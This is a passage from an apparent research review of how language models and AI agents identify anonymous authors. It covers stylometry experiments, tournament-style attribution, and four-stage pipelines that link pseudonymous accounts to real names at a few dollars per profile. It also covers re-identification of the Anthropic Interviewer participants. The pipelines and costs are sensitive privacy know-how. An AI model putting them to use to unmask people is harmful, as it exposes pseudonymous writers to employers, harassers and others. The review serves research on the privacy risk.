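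Both findings can be right, because a model can make a true claim that wasn't the reason for its answer. It might recognize a reviewer's punctuation and then mention, accurately, that this person has published on the topic. DeepSeek named the right ICML reviewer only 5% of the time, but it supplied about a quarter of the claims. If it also supplied a quarter of the claims that Argon checked, at least 84% of its claims had support, even if every unsupported claim was DeepSeek's. In that case, it must often have given true statements in support of a wrong name.

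To find out whether a model's stated reason affects its answer, a researcher has to change that part of the text and see whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this for a related task, telling human writing from AI writing. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text to be older than language models. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, only four of its verdicts on the prose changed, the same number as when they ran the unaltered documents a second time, so the dates seem to have had little effect. The study has no such test for the reasons models give when they name a person.

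### Wrong names from the right circle

Wrong answers offer some evidence too. Opus 4.7 attributed private messages by one of Piper's friends to two other members of the same chat channel. When Piper tried more of that friend's messages, the model named other mutual friends. Given a second friend's writing, it named yet another friend. If she is right that friends pick up each other's writing habits, the model was recognizing the style of a group.

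However, friends also talk about the same things, so the subject matter alone could have led Opus 4.7 to keep naming the other Finnish writer as the author of Järviniemi's messages.

Here too, the model may simply give certain wrong names often, whoever wrote the text. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, trained language models to identify which of 27 novelists wrote a passage of 20 to 50 words. The errors were concentrated on a few authors, whom they call scapegoats. George Gissing was one of the two most common wrong answers for every language model they trained. To show that a model detects a social circle, a study would have to count how often it gives the same names for texts by people unconnected to that circle. Piper doesn't report such a comparison.

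If the effect is real, even a wrong answer could help someone who knows the people involved, because it would point to a small group of friends. The friend who publishes the most would also risk being blamed for what the others write.

### Experiments that control the subject

Several recent experiments vary how much the subject matter can help a model identify an author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave open models the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B picked the right one 69% of the time when the other four came from a random pool spanning many fields, and 42% of the time when they worked on similar topics. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Much of the model's success with the random pool therefore came from the topic.

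Gloire and Mitra attribute the rest to how researchers frame problems. For example, two people may both study classification, but one cares about robustness and the other about efficiency. Gloire and Mitra write that they excluded stylistic cues, which isn't quite true, since the models received the abstracts in their original wording. But their main test counted only the last-listed author as correct, and in many fields that is the head of the group, who may not have drafted the abstract. This makes it more likely that the models were matching research interests than prose. Twenty human researchers took the same test and were right 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing and therefore a poor baseline for judging the models.

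A text's topic can even point to a person who had no part in writing it. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) describes a test in which language models wrote texts on behalf of particular people without seeing samples of their writing. An attribution program still placed the intended person among its top five guesses more often than chance, which the paper attributes largely to overlapping content.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, found a way to adjust the help from content precisely. They trained a classifier to tell English translations of the Bible apart, which works well because every translation contains the same passages. Their measure of overlap is

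α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where C is the passage, S is the translation, H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. At α = 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so the content gives the answer away. At α = 1, every passage appears in all of them, and only the style can help.

With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was right 94.9% of the time at α = 0 but only 55.3% at α = 1, barely above chance. One trained at α = 1 scored about 86% to 89% whatever the overlap. The difference in style could therefore be learned, but the first classifier had relied on an easier clue. That classifier was much smaller than Fable 5.2 and specially trained for the task, so Fable 5.2's accuracy may not drop by the same amount. But the result shows that high accuracy on ordinary texts isn't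 enough to establish that a model uses style. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) reports that accuracy also falls on Reddit when the test uses subreddits left out of training, though a substantial signal remains.

Hicke and Mimno altered passages from novels they had kept out of training. Hiding names harmed attribution little. Hiding function words harmed it a lot, as Mosteller and Wallace would have expected, but hiding the same number of words at random harmed it slightly more, so the models were evidently using rarer words at least as much. Shuffling the word order was also among the most harmful changes, although it keeps every word and so most of the subject matter. That is good evidence that these models use more than the topic, though scrambled sentences are strange input and may reduce a model's accuracy for other reasons.

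### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one piece of information in those numbers. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) reports that probes could distinguish a person's own texts from style-neutral responses that a model wrote to the same inputs. Using the same inputs keeps the subject roughly constant. But one set was written by humans and the other by a model, so the probes may have partly detected that difference instead of the person's style.

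A probe can also succeed by detecting trivial features of the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore compares its authorship probes with classifiers that use only short runs of characters or words, or simple statistics such as sentence length. If a probe does no better than these classifiers, its success does not show that the model adds anything beyond those features.

The essay *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes a more direct method using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many simpler features. A researcher would run one author's texts on many subjects through the model and keep only the features that stay the same across subjects. These should capture what the model has inferred about the author, although they could include opinions or nationality as well as style. The essay reports no results, and outsiders can't try the method on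 Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 because Anthropic doesn't release their parameters.

### An experiment that would isolate style

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes POSNoise, a method that hides a text's content by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels while keeping function words and punctuation. A language model would rarely have seen such text in training, so its failure to name the author would be weak evidence that it relies on content. AI paraphrasing is meant to change the style and keep the content. It lowers accuracy without eliminating it, but some of the original style may survive, so the remaining accuracy may not come from content alone.

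A better experiment would have writers swap ideas. Two columnists a model can already name would each outline an argument on a subject neither has covered in public. A third person would reduce both outlines to plain notes, and each columnist would write up the other's argument. The model would be relying on style if it named the person who wrote the sentences, and on content if it named the person who supplied the argument. The experiment would need many pairs and repeated runs, along with texts by unknown writers to show which names the model tends to guess regardless of the author.

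The TwiceTold dataset includes stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. On stories of this kind, Fable 5.2 labeled the prose as human every time and the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time. It can evidently judge prose and ideas separately, but telling a person from a machine is much easier than telling two columnists apart.

Even having writers swap arguments would leave some cases unclear. A columnist who always concedes the other side's best point before attacking it might do the same with a borrowed argument, and it's hard to say whether that habit is part of how the columnist writes or how the columnist thinks.

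## How well do models match texts by an author they do not know?

A language model can't name people from memory unless its training data included a good deal of their writing, and most people have published very little. It can still identify them by comparing texts, even if its training data included nothing they wrote. For example, a manager who wants to know which of ten employees wrote an anonymous complaint can give a model old emails from all ten and ask whose emails read most like the complaint.

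A match names the author only if the known texts are signed. If all the texts are anonymous, it can show only that the same person wrote two of them. Even that can harm the author, because an identifying detail carelessly left in one text then exposes them as the author of both.

### The first tests

Huang, Chen and Shu (*Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, 2024) showed models one text by each of 10 or 20 people and asked which person wrote another text. They used blog posts from 2004 and emails from the energy company Enron. For comparison, they also tested BERT, an older and much smaller language model that turns texts into embeddings. The table shows the percentage of texts attributed correctly.

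| Method | Blogs, 10 people | Blogs, 20 people | Emails, 10 people | Emails, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| BERT | 50.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain request | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with guidance | 86.7 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 80.0 |

The guidance was to ignore the topic and consider kinds of evidence that forensic linguists use. On blogs by ten people, it raised the model's accuracy from 37% to 87%, but the test had only 30 texts, so the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 26.

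Later work has not found the same benefit. *Sui Generis* (2024) reports that similar guidance for Latin texts mostly made verification worse. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, reran the ten-blogger test with three small open models. The best, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 43% of the time with a plain request and 40% with the guidance. Guidance may have helped GPT-4 Turbo in particular, but there is stronger evidence that models differ widely than that any one way of prompting helps.

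### Same author or not?

Huang and colleagues also tested verification, and GPT-4 Turbo again did best. They used equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs because they had noticed that the models tended to answer "different authors" with other mixes.

In AIDBench, Wen and colleagues used harder pairs of opinion articles from *The Guardian*. Same-author pairs covered different topics and different-author pairs covered the same topic, so a model that relied on topic would usually be wrong. When 150 of 200 pairs shared an author, 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's "same author" answers were correct, compared with 46% when only 50 pairs did.

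GPT-4 Turbo performed about equally well on both mixes, finding roughly half of the true pairs in each. But the second mix contained three times as many false pairs, and there the model's false alarms outnumbered its correct matches. A real search would have a far higher proportion of false pairs, because almost no one in a large pool of suspects wrote the text in question.

On the second mix, the precision of GPT-3.5 and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell below the 25% that random guessing would give. Wen and colleagues write that the models did worse than guessing, but this is true only of those two. Baichuan2, another Chinese model, called almost every pair a match.

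Models do better when they can compare candidates with each other. Given two *Guardian* articles and asked which was by the author of a third, GPT-4 Turbo was right 70% of the time, even though judging by topic would have given the wrong answer. It scored between 76% and 81% on emails, blogs and film reviews. When models answered yes or no to whether texts shared an author, they differed widely on how much similarity was enough for a yes. They don't have to decide that when they choose between two texts.

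Models can also match texts by author within a larger set. Wen and colleagues mixed 50 machine learning papers by five researchers, ten papers each, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to find another paper by the same author as a chosen one. Its first pick was right 70% of the time, compared with 18% for a random pick. When told to ignore the topic, it was right 53% of the time, which suggests that topic helped. The model's scores are imprecise because the test used only ten chosen papers, each tried three times.

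Because a set of 200 papers won't fit into a single request, the researchers had an embedding search select the 50 most similar papers and then had a model choose among those. The search alone put a correct paper first 10% of the time. This rose to 40% when GPT-4 Turbo made the choice and 50% when Kimi did.

### A tournament between texts

*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extended this idea to collections of many thousands of texts. Its method, DAS, first uses an embedding search to keep the texts closest to the target, 2,000 of them in the largest test. It then divides these at random into small groups, and a model picks the two texts in each group that it judges most likely to be by the target's author. DAS puts the chosen texts into new groups and repeats the process until 20 or fewer remain. A text earns points each time it is picked,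 with more points in later rounds. DAS runs the tournament several times with different groups and ranks the texts by their total points.

Here is an invented example with 16 texts in groups of four. In the first round, the model's first choice in each group earns 2 points and its second choice earns 1. In the second round, the first and second choices earn 4 and 2, and the tournament ends with four texts left. Text A is by the target's author, while B and C are by other people who write about the same subject.

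| Text | First tournament | Second tournament | Third tournament | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 4 | 0 | 2 + 4 | 12 |
| B | 1 + 2 | 2 + 4 | 1 + 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 7 |

In the second tournament, the model passes over A in the first round, so anyone who ran only that tournament would choose B. A comes out ahead over three tournaments. But repetition corrects only mistakes that vary from run to run. If the model favors B's style however the texts are grouped, B will keep winning. More tournaments also cannot recover a text that the embedding search discarded at the start.

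The table shows how often DAS placed at least one other text by the target's author in its top 5 or top 20, compared with random picks.

| Collection | Top 5 | Top 5 by chance | Top 20 | Top 20 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reviews | 28% | 0.03% | 44% | 0.13% |
| Blogs | 74% | 0.3% | 94% | 1.2% |
| Enron emails | 74% | 2.8% | 88% | 10.7% |

The collection contains 147,367 reviews from three years of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews without the reviewers' names. Outsiders can't check a match, so nine volunteers supplied 25 test cases from their own reviewing and reported which of the reviews DAS found were theirs. DAS succeeded in 11 of the 25 cases (44%), but with so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

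Chance is also a very weak baseline for reviews, because conferences give reviewers papers in their own field. A plain search for reviews of similar papers would comfortably beat random picks. Zhang and Zhang don't report how well such a search does, and topic similarity might account for much of the 44%. But unlike naming a reviewer from memory, DAS doesn't require the reviewer to have published anything. The researchers say one tournament costs about a dollar.

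The blog and email results look stronger but may be inflated. Both collections have been public for about 20 years, so a model may have been trained on them and learned which posts came from the same blog. Wen and colleagues also noticed that some of the Enron emails still identify the sender or recipient.

The tournament's own contribution is less clear than the paper suggests. Eliminating texts over successive rounds does help, since the top-5 rate fell from 74% to 40% when Zhang and Zhang scored all the blog posts in a single round. They also report large gains over AIDBench's approach with the same model, Qwen1.5-72B. On blogs by two people, for example, DAS scored 95% and AIDBench 67%.

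But that 67% is suspicious. In AIDBench, Qwen's first pick was right exactly 66.7% of the time on both blogs and emails, with no variation between ten groups of authors. When told to ignore the topic, all five models got the same score on emails by five people. To get it, every model would have to be right on exactly two of its three attempts in every group. An error in running or scoring the test is much more likely.

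The research papers allow a better comparison. With five authors, DAS was right 60% of the time, compared with 13% when Qwen was given all 50 papers at once. But in AIDBench, embedding search alone had reached 46%, and adding a single choice by Qwen raised that to 54%. In tests this small, 54% and 60% are hard to tell apart. Using a stronger model made a bigger difference. DAS scored 93% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

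### Giving the model measurements

Stylometry relies on counting, which language models do unreliably when they simply read a text. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang (2026) therefore used ordinary software to measure features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of distinct words. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 these measurements for an unsigned news article and for a journalist's known work. The model also judged the tone and summarized the style.

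In the main test, one or more suspected journalists wrote half of the articles and other people wrote the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and range from 0 to 1.

| Known articles per suspect | One suspect, model alone | One suspect, with measurements | Three suspects, model alone | Three suspects, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.654 | 0.674 | 0.243 | 0.312 |
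| 200 | 0.699 | 0.801 | 0.223 | 0.551 |
| 500 | 0.681 | 0.827 | 0.198 | 0.595 |

A program that attributed every article to a single suspect would score 0.67 by the standard formula, so the model alone was close to useless. A longer archive didn't help it much unless it also had the measurements. With them, the longer archive helped a great deal, probably because an average over hundreds of articles reflects a journalist's habits much more reliably than an average over ten. The improvement leveled off at around 300 articles.

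Vocabulary measurements contributed most. Alone, they scored 0.728 with one suspect and 0.524 with three, while the model's summary of the style scored 0.654 and 0.188. A journalist's count of distinct words is evidently more distinctive than a description such as "formal, with some irony", which could apply to many journalists.

The results show that the measurements help the language model, but the study did not test the measurements without it. A simple classifier trained on the same measurements, like the one Narayanan and colleagues used on blogs in 2012, might do just as well.

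The agent did badly when it had to find candidate authors itself. Using web search and the model's own knowledge, it included the true author in a list of 20 for only 1.2% of articles, and it never named the right person. With a database of journalists and their past articles, the list included the true author for 78% of articles, but the agent's top choice was right for only 7.8%. The agent used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

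### Choosing from a list of names

Gloire and Mitra gave their models five names and no writing samples. A model can do better than guess only if it has already learned something about the candidates, so the test falls between matching texts and naming an author from memory. Llama 3 70B scored 40%, close to Qwen2.5-72B's 42%. Llama's score fell to 37% when the researchers used a different database, which supplied wrong candidates more similar to the true author.

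The 11% for human researchers is harder to explain. Each judged five papers, and together they ranked the true author last in 39% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Something about the test must have steered them away from the right answer. Participants gave each candidate a confidence score, and if they often gave several candidates the same score, the study's method of breaking ties could have produced this result.

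A long publication record made little difference in this test. On average, half of Qwen's total confidence fell on about two of the five names. Those names included the true author 54% of the time when the author was the paper's most published co-author, and 52% when the author was the least published. Models that name people from memory do far better on well-known writers. Obscure people may be less protected when a model chooses from a list, because it can rule out the candidates whose work it knows.

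### Why the scores can't be compared

DAS found another text by the same author for 88% of Enron emails and 44% of conference reviews. The email rate was about 8 times chance, but the review rate was more than 300 times chance. Neither comparison shows which kind of text is more distinctive, because each Enron employee had 49 other emails in the collection, any one of which counted as a success, while a reviewer might have only three or four other reviews among tens of thousands.

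The studies also measure success differently. In Huang and colleagues' test, the model was allowed one guess, while DAS could return 20 texts. A list of 20 may be enough for a searcher who can check each lead by hand, but a manager deciding whom to dismiss needs a single guess to be right.

Tests that look identical can give different results. Habib and colleagues repeated their ten-blogger test with the ten most prolific bloggers in the same collection, and the best score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 43% to 23%. They warn that results from different subsets of this collection are not directly comparable, although studies often compare them. Their own best score, 57% for a style embedding on the original ten bloggers, also needs caution because they reached it only after trying many settings on the same 30 texts. Without that tuning, the embedding scored 37%.

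Differences between models also make the results hard to compare. In the keyword experiment by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 scored 41% from a title and abstract without a list to choose from, almost the same as Qwen2.5-72B's 42% with one. This doesn't show that a list is no help, because Qwen2.5-72B is a much older model and only the last-listed author counted as correct.

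## How are accounts linked across platforms and traced to real names?

People who write under a pseudonym for years usually mention facts about themselves. One comment might mention a city, and another, two years later, a profession or a bad knee. Although each fact fits thousands of people, the combination may fit only one. A searcher can then link two accounts, or trace an account to a real name, without looking at punctuation or function words.

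In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and MATS, a training program for AI safety research, published *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They showed that language models can link accounts and trace them to real names cheaply and for thousands of accounts. Their method relied mostly on what people say, with style as one of several signals. Style hardly counted in one experiment, where a model summarized Reddit accounts and left out traits such as sarcasm and swearing because too many users share them. The researchers suggest combining their method with stylometry in future work, so a searcher who used both might do better than they did.

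### The Netflix Prize attack

The study builds on an attack that is nearly 20 years old. Netflix had published its subscribers' film ratings for a contest, with numbers in place of names. Arvind Narayanan, who later worked on the study of 100,000 blogs, and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that people could still be identified from these ratings. A Netflix subscriber may also rate a few films on IMDb, a public film site. If a Netflix account and an IMDb account give similar ratings to the same obscure films at around the same time, they probably belong to one person. The attack gives rare films more weight, because so many people rate blockbusters that sharing one is weak evidence. It declares a match only if the best candidate scores clearly higher than the second best.

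This works very well on ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) reran the attack on pools of 1,000 Netflix users, after changing some star ratings and dates to imitate the differences between two sites. With eight of a person's ratings, the attack found the right user over 98% of the time. With two ratings, it succeeded 56% or 60% of the time, depending on how large a gap between dates it allowed.

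Ko and colleagues then gave the same task to AI agents, language models that can use tools and take many steps by themselves. From two ratings, GPT-5 found 79% of users and Claude 4.5 found 53%. The paper's abstract compares the 79% with the 56%, but the 60% is a fairer baseline because that version tolerated date gaps as large as the ones the researchers introduced. Still, neither agent needed anyone to design a formula for the task.

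The old attack needs a table of films, star ratings and dates, but most of what people post online is prose, so someone had to read it and fill in the table first. Doing this for a large site was far too much work, and that protected most pseudonymous authors.

### Four stages

Lermen and colleagues used language models to do the reading, in four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. In an invented example, a searcher has the LinkedIn profile of a programmer who has worked for a hearing-aid company in Aarhus, Denmark, since 2019 and has a physics degree from the University of Porto. The searcher wants to know whether she also writes on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. She posts there as "saltmarsh" and never mentions her employer or university, but she has discussed C++, recommended a café in Aarhus, complained about running Bluetooth from a tiny battery and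 recalled learning Fortran for a physics thesis.

In the extract stage, a model reads an account's posts and writes a short profile of the person behind them. It reduces several years of saltmarsh's comments to a few facts about her work, home and education. The model also summarizes the LinkedIn page, because a résumé and forum comments share few words and there would otherwise be little to compare. For one of the Reddit tests, the model also had to leave out temporary circumstances, such as an illness or a job search, which might no longer apply a year later.

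The search stage turns each profile into an embedding and finds the candidates closest to the person sought. It has to use little compute, since checking 987 people against 89,000 accounts one by one would take almost 88 million comparisons. Its ranking is also rough, so Saltmarsh might come seventh, behind several other programmers in Denmark. In one Reddit test, the right account came first for only about 60% of users but was among the first 15 for about 80%. The search stage therefore passes on a shortlist, which had 15 accounts in that test and 100 in the others.

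In the reason stage, a model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate. It can use contradictions that an embedding blurs. For example, the top-ranked account might belong to someone who was complaining about Danish schools in 2009, ten years before the programmer took her job in Denmark. The model can also infer that hearing aids have tiny batteries. In the LinkedIn test, a cheap model chose a candidate or declined to, and a stronger model then examined only the chosen pair.

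In the calibrate stage, the stronger model outputs a confidence rating for each match, and the searcher sets a cutoff for which matches to report. Embedding distance is a poor substitute for this rating. When Lermen and colleagues ranked Reddit users by how close their nearest candidate was, users with a second account in the pool ranked barely higher than users without one.

For one experiment they ranked the matches with a tournament instead. A model looked at two proposed matches, each consisting of a person and an account, and judged which was more plausible. Every match had a rating r, updated after each round, under a standard model of contests in which

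probability that match i beats match j = e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ)

Two matches with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, while a match rated 1 point above its opponent has a 73% chance. After 15 rounds, the searcher can report only the highest-rated matches. In Zhang and Zhang's tournament, DAS, texts competed to be the match for one target. Here the competitors are finished matches for different people, so the method doesn't help someone looking for only one person.

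### How the old attack handles the same pair

As a baseline, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix Prize attack to careers. Their version describes people by 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities, employers and schools, and compares two people by

similarity = total weight of the attributes they share / total weight of the attributes either has

The weight of an attribute is 1/log(1 + c), where c is the number of users who have it. The table applies this formula to the invented example, using natural logarithms, and adds a stranger who has mentioned only C++ and Aarhus.

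| Attribute | Users who have it | Weight | LinkedIn profile | Saltmarsh | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 10,000 | 0.11 | yes | yes | yes |
| Aarhus | 50 | 0.25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hearing-aid company | 5 | 0.56 | yes | no | no |
| University of Porto | 40 | 0.27 | yes | no | no |
| Fortran | 500 | 0.16 | no | yes | no |

Saltmarsh scores 0.36/1.35, or 0.27, and the stranger scores 0.36/1.19, or 0.30, so the baseline picks the stranger. Fortran counts against saltmarsh because the LinkedIn page doesn't list it, and the tiny battery, which is the best clue, isn't an attribute.

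### Three tests with known answers

Lermen and colleagues ran three matching experiments. In each, they either took two accounts that a person had publicly linked and removed the link, or split one person's account in two. The table shows recall, in percent, at cutoffs where 99% or 90% of the reported matches are correct.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Netflix-style attack, 99% precision | Language models, 99% precision | Language models, 90% precision |
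|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1 | 45.1 | 54.2 |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Reddit histories split in time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 38.4 | 67.3 |

Everyone sought in these tests had a match among the candidates, which makes high precision easier to reach than in most real searches.

The LinkedIn test is the most worrying of the three because it starts with a real name and finds what that person writes elsewhere, as an employer could do with a job applicant. Most of the gain came from the reason stage. At 99% precision, search alone found 4.4% of people. Adding a model raised this to 45.1% when the model reasoned at length and 36.0% when it reasoned less. At 90% precision, the amount of reasoning made no real difference.

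The 45.1% figure is uncertain. It corresponds to about 445 correct matches and only four wrong ones, so a couple more confident mistakes could move the cutoff and change the result a lot. The paper also gives 33.0% for the same pool size and precision, without explaining the difference. The two figures for 90% precision, 54.2% and 55.2%, are much closer.

The baseline's 0.1% is one person out of 987. The attack was designed for film ratings and succeeded in Ko and colleagues' rerun, which shows that this is a harsh test of it. The attack's first choice was right for 5.1% of people, but it had no good way to tell which of its choices were correct.

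The film test gives the old attack data closer to the kind it usually uses. Lermen and colleagues took people who had posted in 2024 both in r/movies, Reddit's main film forum, and in at least one of five smaller film forums. They treated each person's r/movies posts as one account and their posts in the smaller forums as another. A model turned the posts into reviews with a title, a date and a rating, though it usually had to infer the rating from the tone. The two accounts had an average of 2.5 films in common, and nearly half the users had only one, which helps explain the low recall. Recall was much higher for people who had discussed many of the same films in both places.

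Lermen and colleagues write that both methods worked from the same titles, ratings and dates. But the language model also checked its chosen match against the full text of the profiles, and their illustration shows it comparing remarks about an actor and a rooftop fight. A list of ratings contains no such remarks, so the comparison between the methods probably favors the language model. It still shows that people can give themselves away by talking about films, even if they never mention a job or a city.

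For the third test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half, and discarded a year of comments in between so that the halves would not discuss the same events. This imitates someone who abandons an account and opens a new one. Each half had at least 100 comments, far more than most throwaway accounts have. Search alone found 38.3% of users at 90% precision. This rose to 47.8% when a model chose from the shortlist, and to 67.3% when the matches were ranked by tournament. The shortlists contained the right account for only about 80% of users, so 67.3% is close to the most this setup could achieve.

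The abstract of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports "up to 68% recall at 90% precision", but the results do not include that exact figure. It most likely comes from the test on histories split in time, where recall was 67.3%. The LinkedIn test also produced 68.3%, but only with a pool of 1,000 candidates. A different version of the abstract, on the ICLR conference website, omits both the 68% and the time-split test, which also suggests that the figure came from that test. Whichever test it came from, the 68% does not apply to the search through 89,000 accounts on another platform, where recall was about 55%.

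### Agents that search the web

All of these tests supply a pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also tested an open-world task, in which an agent is given a pseudonymous account and must find the owner's real name on the web.

One experiment used 338 Hacker News users whose bios linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each account and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, but kept details such as employers, interests and the names of colleagues. An AI agent then named 226 of the users correctly, or 67%. It named 25 wrongly and abstained on nearly all the others, so its precision was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

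Those users had made no effort to hide, and accounts that reveal less are harder to trace. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent named 13 correctly and five incorrectly. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software forum, it named nine correctly and one incorrectly, and abstained on the other 26. Many in this second group wrote about software engineering in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

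Ko and colleagues had similarly mixed results with private records. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent found 10 people whose public records fitted. They also tried 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, with names and addresses masked, and the agent made one identification, which was correct.

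Even the low success rates matter at these prices, because a searcher with $4,000 could try at least 1,000 accounts and keep only the high-confidence answers. Once the searcher has a name, further research is cheap too. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a December 2026 study in which agents compiled dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers for roughly $100 each. In one comparison, $16 of AI use matched what private investigators found for nearly $300. The agent worked out from dates that one volunteer's relationships had overlapped, which exposed an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden.

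### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

The best-known case involving real anonymous people began on December 4, 2025, when Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI system called Anthropic Interviewer conducted the interviews, and 125 of the participants were scientists. Anthropic had removed names and some other details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, noticed that the interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project, and that finding a publication about the project could reveal the scientist's name. A model picked out 24 interviews that discussed published work, and an agent searched the web for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The agent was very confident in its matches for seven interviews. Li compared those transcripts with the publications and accepted six of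 the matches because the methods, results, timelines and team composition all agreed. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author. When a paper has several authors, matching it to an interview doesn't identify the interviewee unless the transcript also shows which author was speaking.

Li told Anthropic within a day. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is hard to reconcile with the interviewer's statement to participants from the general workforce that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Some of the scientists had admitted doubts about their technical skills, and some had criticized colleagues.

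Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, but they rejected two whose transcripts contradicted their academic profiles, leaving nine. They say this is 50% more than Li found, but they tried more transcripts and judged their own matches. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the study, Lermen gives the result as 9 of 125 and says it rests on manual checks because there is no list of correct answers. Ko and colleagues found six scientists, as Li did, but could not tell whether they were the same six because nobody has published the names.

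A detailed match between a transcript and a dissertation is strong evidence, and most of these identifications are probably right. But only the scientists could confirm the identifications, and none of the studies reports asking them to.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The agent initially gave 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them it had only found Anthropic's own dataset online, and in three it had found a business. Wen and Li repeated the searches and kept a person only if at least three of four runs gave the same name. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, with a higher rate among scientists than in the general workforce.

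Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee a correct identification, as Desai and colleagues' repeated Reddit test showed. An agent that has found a matching publication has better evidence than a model judging from a single comment, but some of the 43 may still be the wrong people.

### Searching or remembering

Wen and Li got around the missing answers by creating interviews whose subjects they could already identify. They selected 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, collected facts from web pages these people had linked to, and had GPT-5.4-mini write an invented interview with each. The interviews omitted names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model setups correctly named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. The scoring was generous because a model could offer several names and needed only one to be right.

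A language model wrote every word of these interviews, so the real people's writing style could not have helped identify them. Facts alone were enough to name almost half of them, although these people had unusually public lives and the interviews were designed to include facts from their web pages.

Lermen and colleagues left open whether their agents found every user through search or recalled some from training data, which for most models probably includes Hacker News and Reddit. They argue that recall can't be the whole explanation because longer reasoning improved the results, but this is weak evidence, since longer reasoning might also improve recall. Wen and Li's experiment also helps with this question because they turned search off. Three recent open models still named between 15% and 28% of the people, while GPT-4.1 Mini, from 2025, named 2.8%.

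Search mainly increased the number of confident answers. The open model Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 39% of the interviews with search and 12% without it, and more than 90% of those answers were right in both cases. It often produced the right name before searching, then used the web to confirm it. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra more often found the name in the search results.

The hard part was getting the interviewee to appear in the results, which no setup managed for more than 53.3% of the interviews. When the interviewee did appear, the model gave the right name 91% of the time. Professors were the easiest to identify. Averaged over all the setups, the model's confident answers correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all online and point to one person, whereas an actor shares each film with a large cast.

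### Anonymized court rulings

An earlier study, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), is often cited as evidence that the danger is small. It tested language models on 7,673 anonymized rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Only the court knew who the people were, so it checked the plausible answers. The models identified one person. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) therefore describes the current risk as low for well-anonymized Swiss cases, but acknowledges that it could grow.

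The models in that test had no web search, and the two that found the person were very small by today's standards. The strongest model, GPT-4, was tested on only 50 of the rulings and kept answering that the text did not contain the person's name. But it could often identify people from other texts. When given the opening of a Wikipedia biography with the name hidden, it produced at least part of the right name within five guesses 71% of the time.

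Nyffenegger and colleagues also tested models on seven rulings whose subjects they had already identified by hand from newspaper reports. No model could name any of the seven subjects from the ruling alone. When GPT-4 also received passages that an embedding search had selected from about 1,700 news articles, it identified five, although it gave the full name only once. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how many rulings are at risk, but they suggest that the models failed because they lacked the news coverage, which a current agent can search for itself.

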